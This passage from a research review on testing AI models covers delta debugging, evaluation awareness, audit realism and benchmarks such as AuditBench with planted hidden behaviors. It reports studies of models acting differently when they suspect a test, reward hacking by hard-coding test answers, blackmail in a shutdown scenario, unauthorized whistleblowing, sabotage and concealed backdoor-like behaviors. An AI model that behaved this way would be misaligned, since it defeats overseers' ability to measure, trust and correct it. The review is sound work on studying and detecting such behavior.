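If a target model is biased only on politically charged questions, a tester who uses GPT-5 to write the scenarios might conclude that the target is neutral. The writer's instructions and tools also affect how charged the questions are. Including two charged examples, one from each side, made the questions more charged in both directions. Giving the writer web search and suggesting that it look at the parties' websites produced mostly neutral questions about policy.

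It is less clear whether the writer's reasoning effort matters. Gupta and colleagues say in the main text that it made no meaningful difference, but they report in the appendix that turning reasoning off gave an almost perfect political balance.

Using several writers would help with the differences in charge but would not have helped with cultural questions, because none of the setups produced many of them. The model that plays the user is another source of variation, and changing it shifted Bloom's scores substantially.

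The wording of the seed can also have an effect, so *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) supplements 12 Petri seeds with 12 rephrased versions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead starts each audit from a public transcript of a real coding session. The main aim is realism, but real transcripts should also contain details that no auditor would invent.

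### Turning one failure into a variable

After a search finds failures, the tester still has to work out which of their properties matter. When tests with Petri showed models reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, Anthropic's researchers already had some ideas about the cause. They removed one factor at a time from the scenario and tested seven models. Three factors had a consistent effect: how much freedom the instructions gave the model, whether the organization's leaders were involved, and how serious the wrongdoing was.

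Without such ideas, the tester can compare each input that makes the model fail with the most similar input that doesn't. Deng and colleagues did something like this to measure variety, pairing every attack that worked with the most similar one that didn't. Delta debugging instead creates the second input by removing parts of the failing one.

Zeller and Hildebrandt published the standard algorithm, *ddmin*, in 2002. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) explains that it was first used to shorten bug reports for the Mozilla browser, which often contained long web pages with mostly irrelevant content. The algorithm aims to find a 1-minimal input, which still causes the failure but no longer does if you remove any single part.

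Suppose the search has found an eight-sentence letter that lowers approval from 55% to 20% for an applicant with high debt. Six of the sentences are plain, but sentence 3 is "I'm gonna take my cousins on a trip" and sentence 6 is "I wanna pay it back in two years, no biggie". The screener reacts only when both are present, but the tester doesn't know this.

The algorithm splits the letter into chunks and tests each chunk alone, then tests the letter with one chunk removed at a time. Whenever a shorter letter still causes the low approval rate, it continues with that one. If none does, it splits the letter into smaller chunks.

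| Step | Sentences tested | Approval still low? | Sentences kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4; 5–8 | No; no | 1–8 |
| 2 | 1–2; 3–4; 5–6; 7–8 | None | 1–8 |
| 3 | 3–8 | Yes | 3–8 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 7, 8; then 3–6 | No; yes | 3–6 |
| 5 | 3; 4; 5; 6 | None | 3–6 |
| 6 | 4, 5, 6; then 3, 5, 6 | No; yes | 3, 5, 6 |
| 7 | 3, 6 | Yes | 3, 6 |

This takes 16 tests if no selection of sentences is tested twice, compared with 256 to test every possible selection. The result is 1-minimal because removing either of the two remaining sentences would bring approval back to 55%.

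Each test needs many runs, because the screener rejects even a harmless letter 45% of the time. With one run per test, the screener has a 70% chance of rejecting at least one of the letter's two halves in step 1, which would send the algorithm in the wrong direction. The tester could instead run each letter 50 times and treat the approval rate as "still low" if the screener approves it 18 times or fewer. The 16 tests would then require 800 runs, with about a 7% chance of any mistake.

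Several other things can go wrong:

- **A different cause.** *SEDCoT* (2026), a study of code translation, warns that a test which checks only for failure can reduce an input to one that fails for another reason. A screener might reject a shortened letter because it no longer explains what the loan is for.
- **Redundant cues.** If either casual sentence were enough, the algorithm would keep one and discard the other. The tester could remove the survivor from the original letter and start again.
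- **Length.** Every deletion also shortens the letter, so the tester should check the result with neutral sentences in place of the deleted ones.
- **The choice of parts.** Deleting whole sentences can't isolate a single word or a tone that runs through the entire letter. *AutoDiDact* (2026) describes a way to infer suitable parts, and how they nest, from the failing input itself.

Both surviving sentences are casual, but one also mentions a trip and the other a repayment period, so the tester can't yet tell which feature affects approval. To find out, the tester can write casual and formal sentences that give either a trip or a car repair as the purpose. Adding these to letters from new applicants with low and high debt makes a factorial experiment with eight combinations. If formality is the cause, approval will fall with the casual versions whatever the purpose, and it will fall further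 for applicants with high debt.

*DDOR* (2026) applies the same idea to models that refuse harmless requests. In one example, a model refused to help with a misleading email for a security training exercise, and delta debugging traced the refusal to the words "create misleading". The program then builds new prompts around such fragments, and other models check that the prompts are harmless before they become tests.

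## What if the hidden variable is the model's belief that it is being tested?

Petri's auditor can invent almost any scenario, but the target model may still recognize that it is probably being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, is a hard case for all the methods so far because it may be present in nearly every test and absent in ordinary use. If so, a tester can vary hundreds of other properties without revealing how awareness affects the model's behavior.

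Suppose the loan screener penalizes casual writing only when it believes an application is real. It recognizes 95% of the bank's test applications as tests, perhaps because they have round numbers and made-up street names, and mistakes 5% of real applications for tests.

| | Approved, formal | Approved, casual | Effect of formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener believes it is in a test | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
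| Screener believes the application is real | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Average in the bank's test | 70% | 69% | 1 point |
| Average in use | 70% | 51% | 19 points |

The tester has listed formality and varied it properly, yet finds an effect of one point instead of 19. More runs wouldn't help, because nearly all the new applications would look like tests too. The tester also can't simply add the model's belief that it is being tested to the list of input variables, because that belief is a state of the model. The tester can only change the cues that produce it, and those cues may affect decisions in other ways.

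### Recognizing a test and acting on it

Stated awareness, where the model writes in its reasoning or answer that the situation looks like a test, is the easiest kind to measure. Another language model searches the transcripts for such remarks. This gives only a lower bound on how often the model recognizes a test, since it can do so without mentioning it.

Researchers look for unstated test awareness in the model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Using this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

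*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a different approach, which gives test awareness a visible marker. Researchers trained a model to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles) to its Python code in evaluations but not in ordinary use. If the hints appear and the model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, it has probably recognized one without saying so.

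A model may have either kind of awareness without behaving differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) treats recognizing a test and acting on that recognition as separate properties. It cites an earlier study of 25 models that compared how readily they complied with requests when they thought their outputs were being observed and when they didn't. Only five models had a gap above 1%.

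### What makes an input look like a test?

Cues that a model is being tested can come from the task or from the task's surroundings. Anthropic's examples of task cues are unusual authority and access to sensitive information, which a scenario may need to test anything. Cues from the surroundings, such as a simulated tool that returns inconsistent results, are usually avoidable.

Task cues, such as a harmful request, also occur in real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of real conversations and asked which one was the test. It tended to pick the one with a harmful request. When Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 answered real harmful requests, about 1% of their responses mentioned suspecting a test. Models may therefore suspect a test only rarely in real use, but they may do so most often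 in the conversations that matter most for safety.

Format is another cue. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that some models became worse at recognizing evaluations when they could no longer rely on the format. Their earlier scores had largely measured their ability to recognize benchmark formats.

In September 2026, Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, examined how the cues change as models grow. They gave six small models 400 texts, half from evaluations and half from ordinary use, and asked the models to classify each text and explain their reasoning. A larger model then sorted the explanations by their main reason:

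| Model | Format or artificial details | Inferred purpose or remembered benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 96% | 1.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 69.5% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 32.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 60% | 37% |

These explanations may not reflect what determined the answers, so Singh and Chaudhary also used integrated gradients, the attribution method that adds up gradients between a baseline and the real input. They applied it only to the two Phi-3 models, on 300 prompts that another model had written. In the ordinary version of one pair, someone checking an exercise for a tutoring app asked for the chance of drawing a heart from a deck of cards. The evaluation version was the same question with four options and a blank for the answer.

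The 5% of tokens (words or parts of words) that contributed most to the model's preference for answering "Evaluation" over "Deployment" accounted for about 70% of the total signal in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. The smaller model seems to rely on a few giveaway words, while the larger one draws on more of the text.

These results are useful for finding cues to vary, but they are weak evidence for a general shift. The attribution result compares just two models, and the 300 prompts focused on formatting and artificial details, so they can't show which other kinds of context the larger model uses. Both parts of the study also asked the models directly whether a text came from an evaluation. A model that can answer this question may not consider it during an ordinary task.

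Singh and Chaudhary then tried to change the models' answers on 200 prompts that the models had confidently called evaluations. Rewriting a prompt to resemble ordinary use changed the answer 48% of the time on average. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity, changed it 27% of the time, and combining the two changed it 71% of the time. Rewriting worked better on the three smallest models (54%) than on the other three (42.5%), which fits the idea that small models depend more on surface cues. Singh and Chaudhary call these figures "behavioral flip rates", but the figures measure changes in how the model labels the prompt, not in how it behaves when it does the task.

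### Awareness in *Propensity Inference*

Järviniemi and colleagues estimated how each of the 12 variables from their main experiment on unsanctioned behavior affected the odds that a model would state, without being asked, that it was in a test. They did this for Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which had high rates of such statements in many of the environments.

The strategic variables mostly affected awareness in the expected direction, but not by the expected amount. The researchers expected goal conflicts and threats to matter a lot, since the scenarios often discussed them at length. These at most doubled the odds of awareness, which would raise a 30% rate to 46%. Human oversight and whether the unsanctioned action would work had effects of similar size, though the researchers had expected them to matter less. More filler had a modest effect on two of the three models, and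 the tag around the model's reasoning had no consistent effect. The researchers concluded that awareness may be harder to predict than unsanctioned behavior.

These results also complicate the main experiment. If a goal conflict makes a model more suspicious that it is being tested, the conflict's measured effect on unsanctioned behavior combines its direct effect with any effect of the suspicion. Randomizing the variables doesn't separate these effects. In ordinary use, a similar conflict might cause less suspicion and so have a different total effect.

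### Making tests more realistic

In Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to reduce models' awareness of being tested with a realism filter, a model that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. It also edited the seed instructions, for example by adding specific names and places. On Claude models, the filter alone lowered awareness by a median of 37.2%, the edited instructions alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%.

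Rates of misaligned behavior stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took less unprompted initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and found that this was probably because the more realistic scenarios often put the opportunity to misbehave later in the conversation, among mundane material, where some models missed it. A tester who looked only at the scores could easily conclude that those models behave better when a scenario seems real.

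Kissane and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't depend on what the tested model says. They gave a judge model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked it to identify the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the audit for the real conversation. If the judge is wrong on 8 of 25 pairs, the rate is 32%. A rate of 50% would mean the judge does no better than chance.

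They then gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to build its scenarios from. In each of five scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 had to fix code that could not pass one of its tests, and the user told it not to change the tests. Over 50 audits per condition, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking, which here means getting around the tests instead of solving the problem, did not change significantly.

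This could mean that awareness has little effect on whether Sonnet 4.5 cheats. But a judge that picks correctly in two-thirds of pairs can still usually recognize the audit. Kissane and colleagues also suggest that models might change their behavior only when they are almost certain which situation they are in. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but that result is very uncertain.

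Real materials helped much less in a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown. The win rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the seed, which raised it to 15.0%. Adding the real materials then raised it only to 19.3%, so the task itself seems to have been the main sign of a test.

Win rates also depend on the real transcripts used for comparison. If those are all harmless, the judge can identify the test by picking the more harmful transcript. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* therefore uses a comparison set in which 10 of the 30 real sessions contain misaligned behavior. It also compares each audit's win rate with the win rate of the real session it continues, to check whether the auditor has made the session less realistic.

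### Spending more computation on realism

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* describes a method called critique refinement. Before each turn, Petri's auditor drafts an action, and a copy of the target model criticizes the draft's realism. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the target picks the version that seems more like real use. In the main experiment, the auditor started four drafts in parallel, revised each twice, and used the one that won a knockout tournament.

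| Target model | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Concerning behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

All four models could still usually recognize the audits. The researchers also ran the target inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, which supplies its own instructions and tools. On coding tasks, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but to no more than 3% for four other models. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

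The last column doesn't isolate the effect of awareness on each model, because the audits themselves also changed. The realistic audits were longer, more gradual and less overt, and they followed their seed instructions less closely. GPT-5.5's concerning behavior in ordinary audits came largely from drastic actions such as emailing a regulator. It took these actions when it found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and could not reach a human. The realistic audits never combined these conditions.

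Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests that were part of routine work, whereas ordinary audits of the same seeds made the harm obvious and it refused. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't performed, partly because longer audits gave it more opportunities to do so.

The computation spent on realism could also be used in other ways, such as running longer audits. When the researchers gave ordinary Petri 235 turns per audit instead of 30, which took about as much computation as critique refinement, its worst branches contained more concerning behavior. But even the most realistic branches had an average win rate of only 18% for Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same seeds.

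### Do models behave better when they recognize a test?

Several experiments more directly change a model's awareness that it is being tested. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behavior and adding it reduced that behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews mixed results from other models. In one study, inserting awareness into the reasoning of open models had little effect on their benchmark behavior. In another, awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests.

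A recent change in Anthropic's models suggests that such results can go out of date quickly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding task that tempts models to cheat and added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one environment. Besides revealing the test, the line may have suggested that good conduct counts.

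Google DeepMind found that the effect depends on what kind of test a model thinks it is in. In three sets of scenarios, Gemini took fewer unethical actions when it described the situation as a trap or a safety evaluation, and more when it described it as a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences. In a scenario about an AI facing deletion, for example, it sometimes treated blackmail as the solution to a puzzle. Overall, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often when it clearly recognized that a scenario was artificial as when it did not.

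These correlations don't prove that Gemini's interpretation caused its behavior, but they undermine the common assumption that a model behaves at least as well in a test as in use. If that assumption held, the rate of misbehavior in a test would be a lower limit on the rate in use.

### What recent system cards report

System cards, which developers publish with new models, increasingly include measurements of the model's awareness that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post by cheema, discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator model with access to internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of the test had shaped a choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

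According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. A reader therefore can't tell whether to adjust the measured rate of misbehavior up or down.

Anthropic tried suppressing awareness of being tested in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that model's system card, reports that this increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. So the effect of awareness may differ between kinds of misbehavior within the same model.

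OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider this result together with the findings on the model's awareness of being tested. Google's results are more reassuring. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models opportunities to scheme during coding tasks in Google's own research codebases. The models showed little awareness of being tested and did not scheme unprompted. When they did suspect a test, the cause was usually a prompt encouraging them to act as agents, not the codebase.

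### Realism as a variable with levels

A tester can't set a model's belief directly but can treat realism as an input variable and test the other variables at several levels of it. In the loan example, formality has an effect of 20 × (1 − *p*) points, where *p* is the share of applications that the screener recognizes as tests:

| How the tester makes the applications | Recognized as tests | Effect of formality |
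|---|---|---|
| Template, plus a line stating that this is a test | 100% | 0 points |
| Template alone | 95% | 1 point |
| Template with realistic names and figures | 60% | 8 points |
| Real applications with the listed variables changed | 20% | 16 points |

No level matches ordinary use, but the trend across levels shows an interaction that a test at one level would miss. Extrapolating the trend to 5%, the share of real applications that the screener mistakes for tests, gives the correct effect of 19 points.

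That estimate is correct only if realism changes nothing except the screener's belief that it is being tested. Real applications may also be longer or describe messier finances, and either property could change the effect of formality. The tester should therefore record such properties at every level of realism and, where possible, change one cue at a time in otherwise identical applications. The measured share of tests that the screener recognizes is also uncertain, especially if the screener doesn't state its suspicions. If the screener reacts differently to a puzzle and a safety check, as Gemini seems to, the tester has to vary what kind of test the application appears to be, as well as how realistic it is.

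## Which approaches find hidden behaviors when the answer is known?

In an ordinary test, nobody has a complete list of the properties that affect the target model, so nobody can count how many a method missed. Researchers can get around this by planting a behavior in a model, through training or hidden instructions, and asking an investigator who doesn't know what it is to find it. (The planted biases in *Biases in the Blind Spot* were a limited version of this, because they all came from the program's own list of proposals.)

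Anthropic ran an early test of this kind in 2025. It trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams of researchers. Three teams identified the objective. A person can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so newer tests often use AI agents as investigators.

### AuditBench

AuditBench, published in 2026, compares auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviors, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, becoming much peppier as a conversation goes on, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

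The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. Some models learned from sample conversations in which a model showed the behavior, and others from synthetic documents about a fictional model that had it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning or KTO. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate conversations from which another model had removed any confessions. In KTO, it also received confessions as examples of what not to write. Combining the 14 behaviors with the two ways of planting them and the two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

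The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It could always chat with the target and add to its instructions. The researchers tested 13 configurations, one with chat alone and 12 with an extra tool. They ran each configuration 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration. At the end of a run, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

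| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three tools that generate diverse prompts | 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri conversations from default seeds | 30.9% |

The three most successful tools all use a second model to write 20 or 100 varied situations, with an optional hint from the investigator, and collect the target's output in each. The investigator therefore doesn't have to think of every input itself. One tool also writes the first words of the target's answer, another makes the target write what the user would say, and the third makes it continue raw text outside the usual chat format.

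The Petri result is a weak test of Petri. The default seeds target general misconduct, and few are likely to reveal that a model gets peppier over time. The investigator also received only the 50 conversations that a judge had rated most concerning or bizarre.

Tools that examine the target's internal activity had mixed results. On one of the models that expressed skepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws, the investigator identified the behavior in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose active units pointed to AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two prompt-generating tools, which don't need access to the model's internals.

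The training method also made a large difference. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with synthetic documents and supervised fine-tuning, but in only 22.2% on those trained with sample conversations and KTO. On the second group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A tester who chose a tool by its average score might therefore gain almost nothing from it on similar models.

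The scoring is also generous. A successful run can include nine wrong guesses, each of which a real tester would have to check. An investigator that had memorized the benchmark could name ten of the 14 behaviors every time and succeed in 71% of runs without querying the target.

### Why good evidence doesn't always help

Some tools provided useful evidence but didn't help the investigator find the behavior. AuditBench calls this the tool-to-agent gap and suggests several explanations.

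In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator could make the target continue raw text without help from a second model, it never did so. With this plain version of the tool, the investigator succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviors that were planted with documents and that the prompt-generating version reliably brought out.

Other tools distracted the investigator. When it read Petri summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, and missed behaviors it would normally have found. Another tool adjusted the target's internal activity to make it more honest, but the target often falsely confessed to misbehavior. This tool lowered the success rate by 11 points on the models that were easiest to audit.

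The investigator also misread good evidence. One group of models cheated on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found units for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries directly described the peppy model's rising enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

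AuditBench therefore measures how well a tool works with a particular investigator. Its investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is far behind the best models of late 2026. A stronger one might make better use of the same evidence, which could change how the tools rank.

The researchers also found a behavior that nobody had planted. They used another model to scan 11,060 transcripts for anything unusual, and the scan showed that some targets continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's reply. The cause was a mistake in the KTO data, where 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments.

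### When the tester names the behavior

Finding a behavior is easier if the tester already has a description of it. Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom, a tool that writes scenarios to measure one named behavior. They gave each of ten copies of Claude models hidden instructions to show a different quirk, then ran 50 scenarios on each copy and on the same model without the instructions. Bloom's scores clearly separated the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the instructed one.

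The ten quirks came from an earlier Anthropic project, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), in which a red-teaming agent found seven of the ten planted behaviors without a description. That agent and Bloom differed in many ways, so the gap between seven and nine only roughly indicates how much a description helps. Even with a description, Bloom nearly missed one quirk, increasing pep, when GPT-5 played the user. The instructed and ordinary models' scores then differed by only about one point, compared with about six when other models played the user.

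In November 2026, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, described another way to test for a named behavior. They train the target on blatant examples of it but update only a random fraction *p* of the trainable parameters. The idea is that a model which already has the behavior somewhere needs less training to show it everywhere. They measure this with the ratio

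*R*(*p*) = *e*(*M*ₚ) / *e*(*M*₁)

where *e* scores how strongly a model shows the behavior, *M*ₚ is the target after training with a fraction *p* of the parameters, and *M*₁ is the target after training with all of them. A high ratio at a small *p* suggests a hidden behavior, provided that the ratio is lower for other models or for unrelated behaviors.

Kane and colleagues began with five pairs of small models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by overlooking dangers in a user's plan, but only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. The other never misbehaved. Ten standard techniques for exposing hidden behavior failed to distinguish the models in any pair. But when the researchers trained 5% of the parameters on 450 examples, the model with the hidden behavior learned to show it more strongly in all five pairs. When they trained too few parameters,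 neither model learned anything, and when they trained too many, both learned the behavior.

The method also separated seven AuditBench-style models from ordinary Qwen3-14B, using examples that were related to the hidden behavior but not identical to it. These may have been the easier cases, because the researchers screened 13 models and included only the seven that showed their behavior clearly enough.

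The method worked on behavior that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trained, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviors.

The bank's tester could train the loan screener on examples of unfair rejections and see whether it learns them unusually easily. But the tester would already have to suspect unfair rejections, and the result wouldn't show that casual writing triggers them. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method gives a wrong answer or compared it with other tools in a realistic audit.

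### Are planted behaviors like natural ones?

An investigator who knows that something is hidden may keep looking for longer than a real tester would, and may see problems in a harmless model. All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behavior, so its success rates don't measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) includes a small check for false alarms, in which a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

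Planting a behavior can also leave clues that a natural one wouldn't. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models trained on narrow sets of examples to plant facts or behaviors, and found such clues in the models' internal activity.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) measured how much the method of planting a quirk affects detection. The researchers trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. This fell to 10.8% when the researchers mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, which is more realistic. For models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers,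 the rate was 16.3%. Tests on standard planted models may therefore make internal tools look better than they are.

But artificial training doesn't always make a behavior easier to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases about patients' race, gender or age in medical models. Internal tools found more evidence of the race bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less evidence of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. The auditing agent was most successful on race and least on age. The agent also did much better when the models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79), so these results may overstate how well it finds influences that a model doesn't mention.

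### Naming a behavior and finding its trigger

A tester who wants to know what to vary needs the input variable that triggers a behavior, and most of these tests give credit for describing the behavior itself. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, show how far apart these can be. They trained a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. With this tool, the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. (They seem to have used the models from before the KTO correction, so the 59% isn't comparable with the 58.0% above.)

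The add-on was also tested on nine models that refused ordinary harmful requests but complied when the request was in a cipher. A program summarized the models' descriptions into five guesses, which included the right behavior 57.8% of the time. But the descriptions never mentioned the cipher, so a tester would learn that the model could comply with harmful requests but not which inputs make it do so.

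Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for the trigger without knowing the behavior. They train a reference model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts, then run both models on different prompts. Because the reference model has never learned the hidden behavior, the two should differ most on prompts that trigger it or come close to triggering it.

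One suspect model quotes Voldemort to users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much this model differed from a clean reference model. The ranking scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The researchers had chosen a few of the groups because they were close to the triggers, which may have made the task easier. The method is useful for finding candidates, but it could miss a trigger unlike anything in the prompt set. It also requires the suspect model's weights and a clean reference model.

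In one AuditBench case, the investigator found both the behavior and its trigger. With chat alone, it rarely discovered that some models give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When a tool made two of these models write the user's messages, they often produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated people from different AI companies, and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on the other. A tester might not think to list the user's employer as a variable. But the tool worked because the models' training data included such users, and it might not reveal a bias with a more diffuse origin.

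*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether an investigator can identify the input variables that matter. The study used 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions from ten labeled fields, such as a car's color and horsepower. Each model's decisions depended on one to four of the fields. An investigator saw ten random inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to work out the rule.

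The researchers scored the fields it named with F1, which is 100% for a perfect list and lower if the list omits fields or includes wrong ones. They also trained some models to explain their decisions honestly, some to give false explanations, and some not to explain them.

| Extra information | No explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 60.1% | 64.2% |
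| What the model says when asked why | 65.7% | 80.5% | 56.2% |
| Best gradient-based attribution method | 78.4% | 75.7% | 75.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder units | 63.2% | 58.2% | 64.7% |

Attribution was the only internal approach that consistently helped, and asking the model worked better only when its explanations were honest. This favors attribution, which had done poorly on free text, although the text here came in neatly labeled fields. The result doesn't show that sparse autoencoders are useless for discovery, since the investigator already had the names of all ten candidates.

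We also learn little about factorial experiments from *Pando*, because the investigator couldn't choose the inputs. Wang and colleagues add that *Pando*'s models had lost some of their general abilities in training. When they retrained 80 of the models by another method, one internal tool improved most on those that had regained the most ability. The ranking of tools may therefore partly reflect how Zhong and colleagues trained the models.

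### How the approaches compare

No study in this literature compares all six approaches on the same models with the same budget. AuditBench covers chat, red-teaming and internal tools, while *Pando* covers attribution, sparse autoencoders and asking the model. The comparison between HypotheSAEs and hypotheses from a language model used human outcomes, such as clicks on headlines, instead of a target model's decisions. None of these studies includes covering arrays or factorial experiments. The table below therefore compares what each approach needs and can establish, rather than ranking the approaches by success.

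| Approach | Source of candidate variables | Access needed | What is guaranteed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial testing | The tester's list | Inputs and outputs | Every combination of levels of any *t* listed variables appears at least once | Unlisted variables and levels; failures that need more than *t* variables; failures that occur only on some runs |
| Factorial experiments | The tester's list | Inputs and outputs, often with many runs | Separate estimates of the chosen effects, if the design's assumptions about interactions hold | Unlisted variables; interactions that the design can't separate |
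| Feature attribution | High-scoring parts of real inputs | Outputs for occlusion; model internals for gradients | For some methods, scores that add up to the change from a baseline; a zero score doesn't prove irrelevance | Redundant cues; tone, length and other properties of the whole text; anything absent from the inputs |
| Model-proposed variables | A language model that reads sample inputs or responses | Inputs and outputs | A limit on false positives, if the tester corrects for the number of tests | Anything the model never proposes; properties that it can't edit cleanly |
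| Unsupervised discovery | Groups or units learned from text or activations | Many inputs with their outputs; model internals for some methods | No guarantee of finding a variable; tests on new data limit chance findings | Rare properties; distinctions lost in the embedding; the difference between a cause and something that accompanies it |
| Automated red-teaming | Inputs that a search program invents | Many queries and a reliable judge | A concrete example of each failure it finds, if the failure recurs in new runs | Whatever the search keeps fixed or never generates; the cause of a failure, without further tests |

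## What can be said about variables nobody has found?

Each of the six approaches can miss variables, but a tester can still estimate how often the target model fails, including failures with unknown causes. The simplest way is to test a random sample of inputs from real use. Every property of real inputs, known or not, then appears about as often in the test as in real use, so any failures it causes count toward the total.

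### The rule of three

Suppose the bank's tester draws 3,000 real applications at random, runs the loan screener once on each, and finds no serious errors, such as approving someone with no income. The true rate of such errors, θ, may still be above zero. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − θ)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives θ ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this approximation, known as the rule of three, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/3,000, or one in 1,000.

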